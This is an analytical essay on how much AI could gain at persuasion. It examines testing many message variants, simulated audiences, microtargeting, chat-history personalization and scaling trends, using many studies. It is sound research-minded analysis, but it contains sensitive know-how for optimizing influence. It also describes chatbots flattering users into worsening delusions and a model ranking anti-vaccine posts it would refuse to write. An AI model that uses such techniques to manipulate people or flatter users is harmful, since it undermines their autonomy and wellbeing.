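These cases are evidence that some people's beliefs can change drastically while they are talking to a chatbot. They do not show how often this happens, because people who use chatbots just as heavily without harm rarely make the news. Cause and effect can also be hard to separate. Someone at the start of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night because of the episode, and the chatbot may then make it worse by agreeing with everything they say.

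In a typical account, the user brings an idea and the chatbot praises and develops it. Nobody seems to have chosen these beliefs in advance. Barnes notes that brain damage or drugs can make people certain of absurd things, such as that impostors have replaced their family, but that inducing one particular belief seems much harder. A chatbot that inflates someone's belief in their own genius might fail to make them support a tax or join a party.

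A user who has come to rely on a chatbot more than on friends and doctors might accept a suggestion from it that they would reject from a stranger. Whoever controls the chatbot could exploit this trust even if they never planned to create it, but only with users who already rely on it this much.

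## How much is gained by testing many versions of a message?

A charity that is unsure how to word an appeal can send two versions to a thousand people each and keep the one that raises more money. Advertisers and political campaigns have done this for decades, but they have to pay for every version and find people to read it. An AI can write a thousand versions in minutes, and it might also be able to simulate how readers would respond. Testing many versions this way is the second advantage people claim for AI persuaders, after tireless conversation.

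### The loop

The persuader writes several versions of a message, shows them to people or to a simulated audience, scores the responses and keeps the best version. Then it writes new variations on that version and tests those in the same way.

The simplest way to score variants is an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to versions and compares the results. Detecting small differences this way takes many participants. Suppose answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and one message moves the average answer 1 point more than another. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 9,800 people per message.

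An A/B test also keeps showing people a message long after it has fallen behind. Bandit algorithms instead show more people the messages that are doing well and try the others only occasionally. This means fewer people see poor messages, but only if results arrive quickly enough to guide the next choice.

A persuader can also train a scoring model on many pairs of messages from past tests, each labeled with the winner, until the model can predict the winners of new pairs. It can then score a message without anyone reading it. The study that compared 19 models used a scoring model to pick the most promising of a chatbot's candidate replies.

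### The value of picking the best

Suppose the true persuasive effects of the variants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of T. The persuader can't observe the true effects, only scores that have a correlation of r with them. If it picks the highest-scoring of n variants, the true effect of that variant will exceed the average by about

gain = r × T × E(n)

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so testing 1,000 variants instead of 10 only about doubles the gain.

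For example, suppose T is 1 pp, the standard deviation of answers is 25 points, and 625 people see each variant. Each variant's average answer then has a sampling error of 25 / √625 = 1 pp, the same as T, so r = 1 / √(1² + 1²), or 0.71. Testing 100 variants takes 62,500 people and gains 0.71 × 1 × 2.51, or about 1.8 pp.

A simulated audience might reach an r of only 0.5, but testing extra variants on it costs almost nothing. Testing 1,000 variants this way would gain 0.5 × 1 × 3.24, or about 1.6 pp, without any respondents.

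| How the persuader scores variants | Variants | People | r | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 people each | 10 | 6,250 | 0.71 | 1.1 pp |
| 625 people each | 100 | 62,500 | 0.71 | 1.8 pp |
| 625 people each | 1,000 | 625,000 | 0.71 | 2.3 pp |
| 6,250 people each | 10 | 62,500 | 0.95 | 1.5 pp |
| About 62 people each | 1,000 | 62,500 | 0.30 | 1.0 pp |
| Simulated audience | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.6 pp |

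Testing more variants can even make the result worse. If 62,500 people are available, splitting them among 1,000 variants leaves only about 62 people for each, so which variant scores best depends mostly on luck.

Testing in stages is more efficient. If half of the 62,500 people judge all 100 variants and the other half judge only the ten best, the gain rises from 1.8 to about 2.2 pp. A simulated audience could replace the people in the first stage. If it picks the ten most promising of 1,000 variants and 6,250 people judge those ten, the gain is again about 2.2 pp with a tenth of the respondents. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) favors using AI predictions to supplement human data, because simulated answers alone are unreliable.

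However, testing more ordinary variants won't produce an irresistible message. With T at 1 pp and perfectly accurate scores, a persuader would need about 10²³ variants to find one that is 10 pp better than average. This estimate assumes a bell curve, which may be wrong at the extremes, since a few messages could be far better than the rest. But then the case for testing depends on such messages existing, and writing more ordinary variants would not help.

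Each repeat of the loop adds less than the last. Suppose the new variants are on average as good as the winner they came from, but the spread in their effects is half that of the previous round because they resemble that winner. With 62,500 new people each time, the second round adds about 0.6 pp and the third about 0.15 pp. The gains shrink faster than the spread because sampling error stays the same while the differences between variants get smaller. To keep improving, the persuader needs new kinds of messages, not just new wordings.

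### The winner's curse

The best score in a test usually overstates how persuasive the winning message is. The message won partly because it was better and partly because it was lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next audience. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In the example with 100 variants, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 pp, so the winner appears to be 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5 pp better than average. Only a fraction r² of that lead is real. Here that fraction is half, which gives the 1.8 pp from the formula. If the average variant has an effect of 5 pp, the winner will appear to have an effect of about 8.5 pp, when its true effect is about 6.8 pp. To get an unbiased estimate, a persuader has to test the winner again on new people.

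The winner's curse gets worse as the true differences shrink. If T were 0.34 pp and nothing else changed, the winner would appear to be 2.7 pp better than average but would really be only 0.27 pp better. Reducing T by two thirds would reduce the real gain by about 85%.

### What campaigns gain from testing

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found a T of 0.34 pp among video ads from the 2020 American presidential election. The paper analyzed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched one of 617 ads or an unrelated public service video and then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive contained every experiment of this kind, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

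The last column of this table uses the formula to estimate what a campaign could get by picking the best of ten such ads if it could measure their effects perfectly.

| Ads | Average effect | Spread of true effects (T) | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.27 pp | 1.42 pp | 4.5 pp |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.18 pp | 0.47 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.85 pp | 0.34 pp | 1.4 pp |

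The differences between ads were small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. The spread was on average about half the size of the effect, so an ad 50% better than average was not unusual.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign to estimate what testing is worth. They assumed that the campaign pays $15,000 to produce an ad, $2.50 per test participant, and $200 in advertising for each vote gained without testing. The simulated campaign chose its ad using noisy test scores, but the researchers credited it with the ad's true effect, so the winner's curse did not inflate the results.

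The best strategy was to spend 10–13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 25,000 votes without testing and 40,000 with it. One with $1 million would gain about 6,600 instead of 5,000. Testing helps rich campaigns more because they can afford better tests and then show the winning ad to more people.

AI would change this calculation mainly by making ads cheaper to produce. At the prices above, one ad costs as much as 6,000 respondents. If AI could write and film ads for almost nothing, respondents would become the main expense. The 62,500 people in the earlier example would cost about $156,000, which is affordable for a large campaign but not for a local one.

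Human campaigns already test many versions of their messages. A single firm, Swayable, tested ads in every Senate race that forecasters considered a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Testing therefore gives an AI a much smaller advantage over a professional campaign than over a human writing alone.

The simulation also assumes that the differences between ads shrink in proportion when the ads move from a survey to real life, which nobody has properly tested. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* divides survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field. Testing can therefore raise the return on a large advertising budget by more than half while making almost no difference to any one voter.

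### Why nobody can skip the test

If researchers knew what makes an ad persuasive, campaigns could save the money they spend on testing. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate the ads on features such as tone, emotion, type of speaker and use of facts, then checked whether these features predicted persuasive effects in the three sets of races. The results were inconsistent in 38 of 39 comparisons. The exception was pushiness, which was associated with larger effects on how favorably people viewed the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but not on how they intended to vote.

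What worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, which is a problem for a scoring model that learns from one election and has to choose messages for the next. The researchers also reanalyzed tests of policy ads that others had run twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again, so such a model may still work within a single campaign.

An AI might notice patterns that the assistants' list of features missed. Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk compares complicated persuasion strategies to complex engines, which work well only after a lot of refinement. In his example, an AI learns from millions of conversations that it can raise its success rate with a certain type of person from 10% to 50% by challenging them on one topic, sympathizing, and returning a week later with the real argument.

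About 17 people per group would be enough to confirm an effect that large. Advertisers have run enormous numbers of tests, so they would probably have found such a strategy if it fit into a single ad. They have had much less opportunity to test sequences that stretch over weeks. But a sequence of ten steps with five options at each has almost ten million versions, too many to try one by one, so an AI would have to generalize from a small fraction of them.

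### Can an AI stand in for the audience?

Simulated audiences would replace human respondents if they were accurate enough. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments that had involved 119,330 real people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects, even for studies that appeared after the model's training. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

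This correlation can't simply replace r in the formula, because the 469 effects came from experiments on very different subjects. It's easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to rank 100 versions of the same appeal. Suppose the true effects in the archive had a spread of 5 pp. A correlation of 0.85 would then mean a typical error of about 3.1 pp. If the model made errors of the same size on versions with a spread of 1 pp, its r would be only about 0.3. With 1,000 versions, the gain would be 1.0 pp, compared with 2.8 pp if r were 0.85.

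The study also included a test closer to this task, using 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, though still similar to those of pooled experts.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in an article on the study. Exaggerating every effect equally doesn't change which message ranks first, but it could lead a campaign to spend money on a message that barely works. Hoq and Weninger (2026) found a similar problem in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, which gave models the same survey experiment as real participants. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but didn't reliably reproduce their size.

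AI simulations of A/B tests have had mixed results when checked against companies' own records. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 marketing tests at Amazon and found that an off-the-shelf model systematically overestimated the effects. That study and *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) both found that simulations agreed with real tests about which version was better 70–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *SimGym* (2026) describes simulated shoppers on an e-commerce platform with millions of merchants and calls their predictions reliable.

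Simulated audiences are worse at representing particular groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for their answers. No model predicted the answers better than the best simple statistical method using the same details. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that method.

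The models also relied heavily on stereotypes. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. When Chen and colleagues used the simulations to choose which group a message should target, the choice was wrong in 50–72% of cases. Larger models did no better than small ones. However, the study covered only models that were given a demographic description and no further training.

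### Learning from what people click

Further training can help a great deal. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used thousands of headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. Models were given pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and had to pick the one with the higher rate.

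An 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, was right 53.7% of the time when the researchers asked it which headline a reader would click. After they trained it on real clicks, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time without this training. Even a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training.

If the headline pairs were random draws from a bell curve, 72.1% accuracy would correspond to an r of about 0.64 and 86.5% to about 0.91. But Jung and An left out pairs with similar results, so r would be lower for a typical set of headlines. When choosing among all of an article's headlines (about four on average), the trained model picked the best one 46% of the time.

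The results were less impressive for other behavior. Training helped to predict likes on short videos, but it gave no clear advantage in predicting news clicks when the untrained model was also given the reader's past clicks. Neither kind of model did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Reactions to social media posts are hard to predict too. Jung and An point out that the agents in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) did worse than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

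For persuasion, the difficulty is getting the right data. A website can collect millions of clicks a day without asking anyone, but learning whether a message changed someone's mind usually takes a survey. Researchers have begun to assemble such data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated audiences improved after training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. A social media company or a chatbot developer could collect far more.

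### Ads that an AI has optimized

Meta has tried much of the loop on real customers. Its advertising tool suggests new versions of an ad's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model, AdLlama, to write versions that get more clicks. Meta first trained a scoring model on past ads that differed only in their text. AdLlama then wrote ads, received scores for them and learned to write more like those that scored highly.

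Meta compared AdLlama with an earlier model that imitated good ads but had not learned from clicks. In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, it randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two more clicks per thousand views. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 13%, so the true improvement could be negligible or twice the estimate.

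A 6.7% gain is worth a lot of money to a company that sells advertising on Meta's scale, but it is weak evidence of superhuman persuasion. The experiment compared two AI models with each other, not with a human copywriter, and both models were small and are now old. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, and Facebook's system then favored the versions that did best, so AdLlama's contribution came on top of substantial existing selection.

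AdLlama went through only one round of the loop, because it was trained on old ads and not on the results of its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those results back to the model so that it could discover new approaches and follow changing tastes. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that does learn from live clicks and counts an ad as successful only if it beats the human-written text for the same product.

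### Flaws that the search finds

A persuader who optimizes messages for a scoring model's approval may exploit the model's mistakes instead of writing better messages. The small model in Jung and An's study gave higher scores to headlines with question marks until the researchers trained it on clicks, although real readers clicked those headlines less. An AI trained to maximize those early scores would learn to write too many questions. AdLlama tended to write overly long ads during training, so Meta subtracted points for length and for straying too far from the original model's style.

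Testing more variants makes this problem worse. Suppose a simulated audience has an r of 0.5, and 1% of variants contain a trick that raises their score by three standard deviations but has no effect on people. A set of ten variants will usually contain no trick, and picking the best gains 0.8 pp. A set of 1,000 will contain about ten variants with the trick, and one of those will almost always score highest. The persuader is then in effect picking the best of ten, so it again gains only 0.8 pp instead of the 1.6 pp it expected. If the trick annoys real people, the chosen message may be worse than an average one.

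Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade. Jung and An cite research in which simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. A sales pitch that works on such customers may fail on anyone with a serious objection. Testing the best versions on real people catches most of these failures, but it brings back the cost and delay the simulation was meant to avoid.

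A flawed simulation can still be good enough to do harm. Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 could help identify the existing social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Testing messages is fastest when the outcome is immediate. A website can find out within hours which headline gets more clicks and try new ones that day. A campaign that wants to know which ad wins votes has to wait for an election, which comes only every few years, and the secret ballot hides how each viewer voted. Someone trying to change a person's religion or loyalties might have to wait even longer to find out what worked.

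Persuaders therefore optimize something they can measure sooner. Meta used clicks, even though its advertisers mostly want sales, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Campaigns ask people how they intend to vote right after showing them an ad. But the ad with the largest immediate effect may not have the most lasting one, and Hewitt and colleagues found little research on whether some messages fade faster than others.

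The formula can include this problem. Suppose the results of a test on people have a correlation (r) of 0.71 with the immediate effects of 100 variants, and the immediate effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the effects six months later. If the test's errors are unrelated to the lasting effects, its correlation with those effects is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.35. If the lasting effects have a spread of 0.2 pp, the gain after six months is 0.35 × 0.2 × 2.51, or about 0.18 pp, which is a tenth of the apparent gain on the day of the test.

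## How much does it help to model each person's psychology?

Testing finds the message that works best on average, but a persuader who knew each target's history, fears and values could choose a different appeal for each one. To win support for a new school, it might tell a worried homeowner that house prices will rise and a lonely neighbor that the school will bring people together. This is personalization, the third advantage people claim for AI. In politics it is usually called microtargeting.

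Good salespeople have always read each customer's psychology face to face. Doing this for millions of people requires profiling each person and writing each message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) points out that software could already estimate personality from Facebook likes or credit card spending, and that language models can now write the messages too.

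A persuader can model a person using demographics such as age and political party, personality, which it may infer from online behavior, beliefs the person has stated, or long private records such as years of messages and chatbot conversations. Most experiments with AI have used demographics or stated opinions, and hardly any have used long records.

### When personalization can help

Personalization helps only if people differ in which message persuades them most. Suppose a campaign for a new tram line has one message about cheaper travel and another about cleaner air. Half the voters rent their homes and half own them. The table gives the messages' persuasive effects in two imaginary towns.

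| Town | Message | Renters | Owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | Cheaper travel | 8 pp | 4 pp | 6 pp |
| Easton | Cleaner air | 5 pp | 3 pp | 4 pp |
| Weston | Cheaper travel | 8 pp | 2 pp | 5 pp |
| Weston | Cleaner air | 3 pp | 6 pp | 4.5 pp |

In Easton, renters are easier to persuade than owners, but the travel message works better on both groups. The campaign should therefore send it to everyone, and personal data can't improve the choice of message. In Weston, sending everyone the travel message moves the average voter by 5 pp, while sending each group the message that works better on it moves the average voter by (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 pp.

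Even in Weston, targeting requires accurate data. A voter who gets the wrong message moves by only 2.5 pp on average. If software correctly guesses 70% of the time whether a voter rents or owns, the campaign achieves 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 2.5, or about 5.7 pp, instead of 7, and loses most of the gain from targeting. Below about 56% accuracy, it would do better to send everyone the travel message.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages tend to sway people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways.

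### Personalized compared with what?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely quoted evidence for personalization. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, each arguing an assigned side for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

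The odds that people agreed more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people agreed with a human opponent afterwards, the odds would be 30 / 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which means about 44% would agree. That is an increase of 14 percentage points, far less than 81. In a simpler analysis, the AI's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

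The same result can be expressed as a win rate. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). Two equally good persuaders would each win 50% of the time.

Neither number shows how much the personal data helped, because the groups compared differed in both the persuader and what it knew. Isolating the data's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without them. The paper originally reported a significant difference between these two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personalization may have helped a great deal or not at all. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*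 (2026) still cited 81.2% as the effect of personalization itself.

The debates are more informative about AI persuasion in general. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more. It still did at least as well as they did, without the high throughput that gave AI its lead over elite debaters. However, its opponents here were ordinary participants.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot tailored its answers to each person's preferences. Personalization looked like the chatbot's most effective strategy until a fourth experiment added a chatbot that didn't personalize, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

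The personality research by Matz and colleagues has a similar weakness. In most of their seven studies, which had 1,788 participants in total, people judged messages that AI had written for different kinds of people. One iPhone ad, for example, was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were significant and in the expected direction. But extraverts may prefer the first ad only because the second puts them off, in which case a neutral ad might do just as well.

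Only the last study compared personalized ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had, fitting each ad to the person's most extreme trait. People who saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad. The difference was not significant for Nike sneakers.

Nobody had to pay for the trip or the shoes, and what people say about a message can be a poor predictor of what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality or emotional language changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing their donations to charity.

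*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants read six short charity appeals and divided a real 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some fitted a different kind of person, and some were generic. One experiment, with 658 people, found a penalty for mismatched appeals, while the other, with 642, found a gain from accurate personalization.

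Small gains can still matter to a campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) estimated that matching political ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, or about 1 in 40.

### Guessing or learning what works

Two large experiments on political microtargeting had different results, perhaps because they chose messages differently. Hackenburg and Margetts asked GPT-4 to write a 200-word argument on one of four issues for each reader. They gave it between one and nine facts about some of the 8,587 American participants, such as their age, religion and party. For the others, they gave it either no information or false information.

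The tailored messages had an average effect of 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages based on false information had an effect of 3.1 points. Messages tailored to nine facts about a person were no more persuasive than messages tailored to one. On two of the issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, tailoring made the messages significantly less persuasive.

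Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to everyone. Or GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for a stereotype, such as a typical Democrat unlike most actual Democrats. Stereotypes also make simulated audiences unreliable for choosing which group to target with a message.

Ben Tappin and colleagues used data to choose the message instead. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they showed video ads about immigration reform or universal basic income to randomly chosen members of a group of more than 23,000 people. A model learned from the results which ads worked on whom. The researchers then recruited over 5,000 more people and showed each of them the best ad overall, a random ad, or the ad the model had picked for that person.

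Targeting ads by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved people by 3 percentage points, for example, targeting would move them by up to about 5. Using more characteristics added nothing. The advantage of targeting differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

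A lack of data could explain why. Suppose 500 people see each ad. Splitting them by party leaves about 250 in each group, so each group's average answer has a sampling error of about 1.6 pp if the standard deviation is 25 points. Splitting them by four yes-or-no characteristics leaves about 31 people in each of 16 groups, and the error grows to 4.5 pp. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model that assumes similar groups respond alike, but this makes the targeting less precise.

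Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the ten facts GPT-4 had about each person were too crude, and that personality and moral values would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that characteristics such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the data real campaigns have. They agreed that richer data might help.

Campaigns may also be making simpler mistakes. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff, who are often young, progressive and highly political, mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. Fixing this requires a better understanding of the average swing voter, but no data about individuals.

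### Tailored wording and tailored arguments

Mentioning someone's job in a message doesn't necessarily give them a better reason to agree. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' recommendation, and for some participants it explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. The arguments were the same in every version, so the experiment tested only the wording. The AI also announced that it was using the person's background, which may have seemed forced.

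In the debunking experiments, conspiracy believers told the AI why they held their beliefs. The experiments did not isolate the effect of personalization, but their success suggests that a persuader gains more from knowing someone's reasons for a belief than from knowing their age or personality.

Knowing which side someone is on may not help an AI much in persuading them. In the study of 19 models, giving the AI a person's demographics or initial attitudes made it only slightly more persuasive. From an opinion rating of 20 out of 100, the AI can infer that a person dislikes a policy, but not whether they object to its cost or distrust the government.

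A persuader can often learn a person's reasons by asking, so the most promising kind of personalization may not require secret data. Such personalization is also harder to prevent, because privacy laws can limit what a company collects in advance but not what a person volunteers in conversation.

### What chat histories add

Chat histories may contain reasons, fears and hopes that no survey covers. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny calls them a window into private thoughts and notes that a chatbot could prompt people to reveal more.

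The best recent test of chatbot memory measured reliance on advice, which is related to but distinct from persuasion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and a third had no personal information.

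People felt closer to the AI each day, but personalization had no detectable effect on how close they felt. It also didn't make them accept more of the impossible suggestions in a final task. People who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could easily be chance.

On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalized version. They may have found it intrusive that an AI seemed to know them. But the version with memory had no stored information about them yet, so the instructions to personalize may have made its advice worse.

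Teeny also thinks that personalization can backfire if it feels creepy. But telling people about it may not be enough to stop it from working. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that personality-tailored political ads kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the tailoring (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

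We can learn little from five days of advice about an AI that has years of records and a particular goal. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed for that situation. Across years of conversations with each target profile, the system records what the two sides discussed, how trusting and receptive the target was, which strategies worked and how the target negotiated. Like Tappin's model, it can learn from results instead of guessing from a description.

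### Would deeper data reveal hidden levers?

Some people expect much more from such records. They think almost everyone has some appeal that would move them a great deal, and that surveys include too few questions to reveal it. A message about ambulance delays might have an enormous effect on someone whose mother died waiting for an ambulance, but an experiment that sorts people only by age and party would not detect this.

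The existing experiments can't rule this out. A person can see only one message first, so nobody can observe how they would have responded had they seen a different one first. Researchers therefore compare groups, which reveals differences in how people respond only when those differences correlate with something the researchers measured.

Suppose ten messages are equally good on average, but their effects on any one person vary around that average with a standard deviation of S. If the persuader's predictions of this variation have a correlation of r with the actual effects, the formula for testing messages implies that choosing the message with the best predicted effect for each person gains about r × S × 1.54. The values of r and S remain unknown.

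If S is 1 pp, even perfect knowledge of everyone adds only 1.5 pp. If S is 5 pp, rough predictions (r = 0.3) add 2.3 pp and excellent ones (r = 0.9) add 6.9 pp. The weak results for demographics suggest that r × S is small when the persuader knows only demographics, but they don't show which of the two is small. Private records could help a lot if the problem is r, but more data can't help much if S is small.

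S probably depends on the subject. It may be large for conspiracy theories, which people believe for many different reasons, and small for an unfamiliar policy with one obviously strong argument in its favor. This would explain why tailoring seems to matter more for conspiracy beliefs than for policy opinions.

Knowing what someone fears is also not enough to know how to use that fear to persuade them. A reminder of a dead parent might persuade the target, or it might end the conversation. The AI would have to try it to find out, but it would get only a few attempts with each person, and each attempt may change how they respond to the next. It would have to learn mostly from other people with similar histories, who may differ from the target in the way that matters.

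Parents often know more about their children's histories and fears than any database contains. Yet many parents of Unification Church members could not persuade their children to leave, and some paid kidnappers instead. An AI might make better use of the same knowledge, and it would have no old family arguments to overcome, but these failures are evidence against the idea that intimate knowledge is enough to persuade someone.

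Researchers could directly test how much modeling a person's psychology helps by asking volunteers to donate years of chatbot conversations. An AI could then argue with each volunteer about several issues, using the volunteer's own history, a stranger's history or none. If the AI were much more persuasive with the volunteer's own history, that would be the first good evidence that it can find hidden ways to persuade a particular person.

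### Bribes and blackmail

Private information can also help someone get their way without persuading anyone. In one online experiment, the writer of a newsletter about prediction markets opened a play-money bet on whether other users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and promised to try hard to settle it as "no". After a month of arguments, jokes and threats, the writer chose "yes", partly because users had pledged about $4,000 to charity. One reader of the account concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, so AI will easily become superhuman at persuasion.

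That conclusion confuses persuasion with inducement. A persuader changes how the target sees the available options, while someone who offers a bribe or makes a threat changes the options themselves. A colleague's argument for keeping a report secret is just as good or bad after the colleague leaves the company, but an offer of $4,000 to keep it secret is no longer a reason once the money is withdrawn. An empty threat, however, counts as manipulation because it works through a false belief.

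Inducement also has different limits from persuasion. Bribing a thousand people at $4,000 each costs $4 million, while an AI can repeat an argument a thousand times for almost nothing. A rival can outbid a bribe, and a blackmailer needs a damaging secret and a credible way to reveal it.

Someone offering a bribe still benefits from knowing what the target values. The newsletter writer already had plenty of the site's play money, so offers of more did not work, but donations to charity did. The user the writer found most persuasive had used AI to write messages and to search the writer's online posts for personal details. Competing users were offering real donations at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those details helped.

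## Will persuasive ability come early, and does it have a ceiling?

Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. Whether this is likely depends on what makes an AI more persuasive. If it is mainly the size of the model, persuasion will improve alongside the other abilities that improve with size. If developers can train for persuasion directly, a very persuasive AI could arrive earlier, and a much smaller company could build it. But if there is a limit to how far anyone can move people's opinions, larger models and direct training may not make AI much more persuasive than it already is.

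### What makes an AI more persuasive?

The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), the study of 19 models that *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political positions. Participants talked with an AI for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its strategy and the information it had about the participant to measure the effect of each.

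| Change | Persuasive effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 pp | 3.6 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Reward model choosing the replies (commercial models) | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
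| Ten times as much computing power in training (projection) | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp |

Conversation made the largest difference. A written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

### What a logarithmic trend means

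Researchers often measure a model's scale by its compute, the number of calculations used to train it. Among 17 models without special persuasion training, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The trend is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

The best models of early 2025 had an effect of about 10.6 percentage points. If the trend continued, each tenfold increase in compute would add 1.6 points, giving 12.2 points at ten times their compute, 13.8 at a hundred times and 15.4 at a thousand times. Each gain of 1.6 points would take ten times as much extra compute as the one before.

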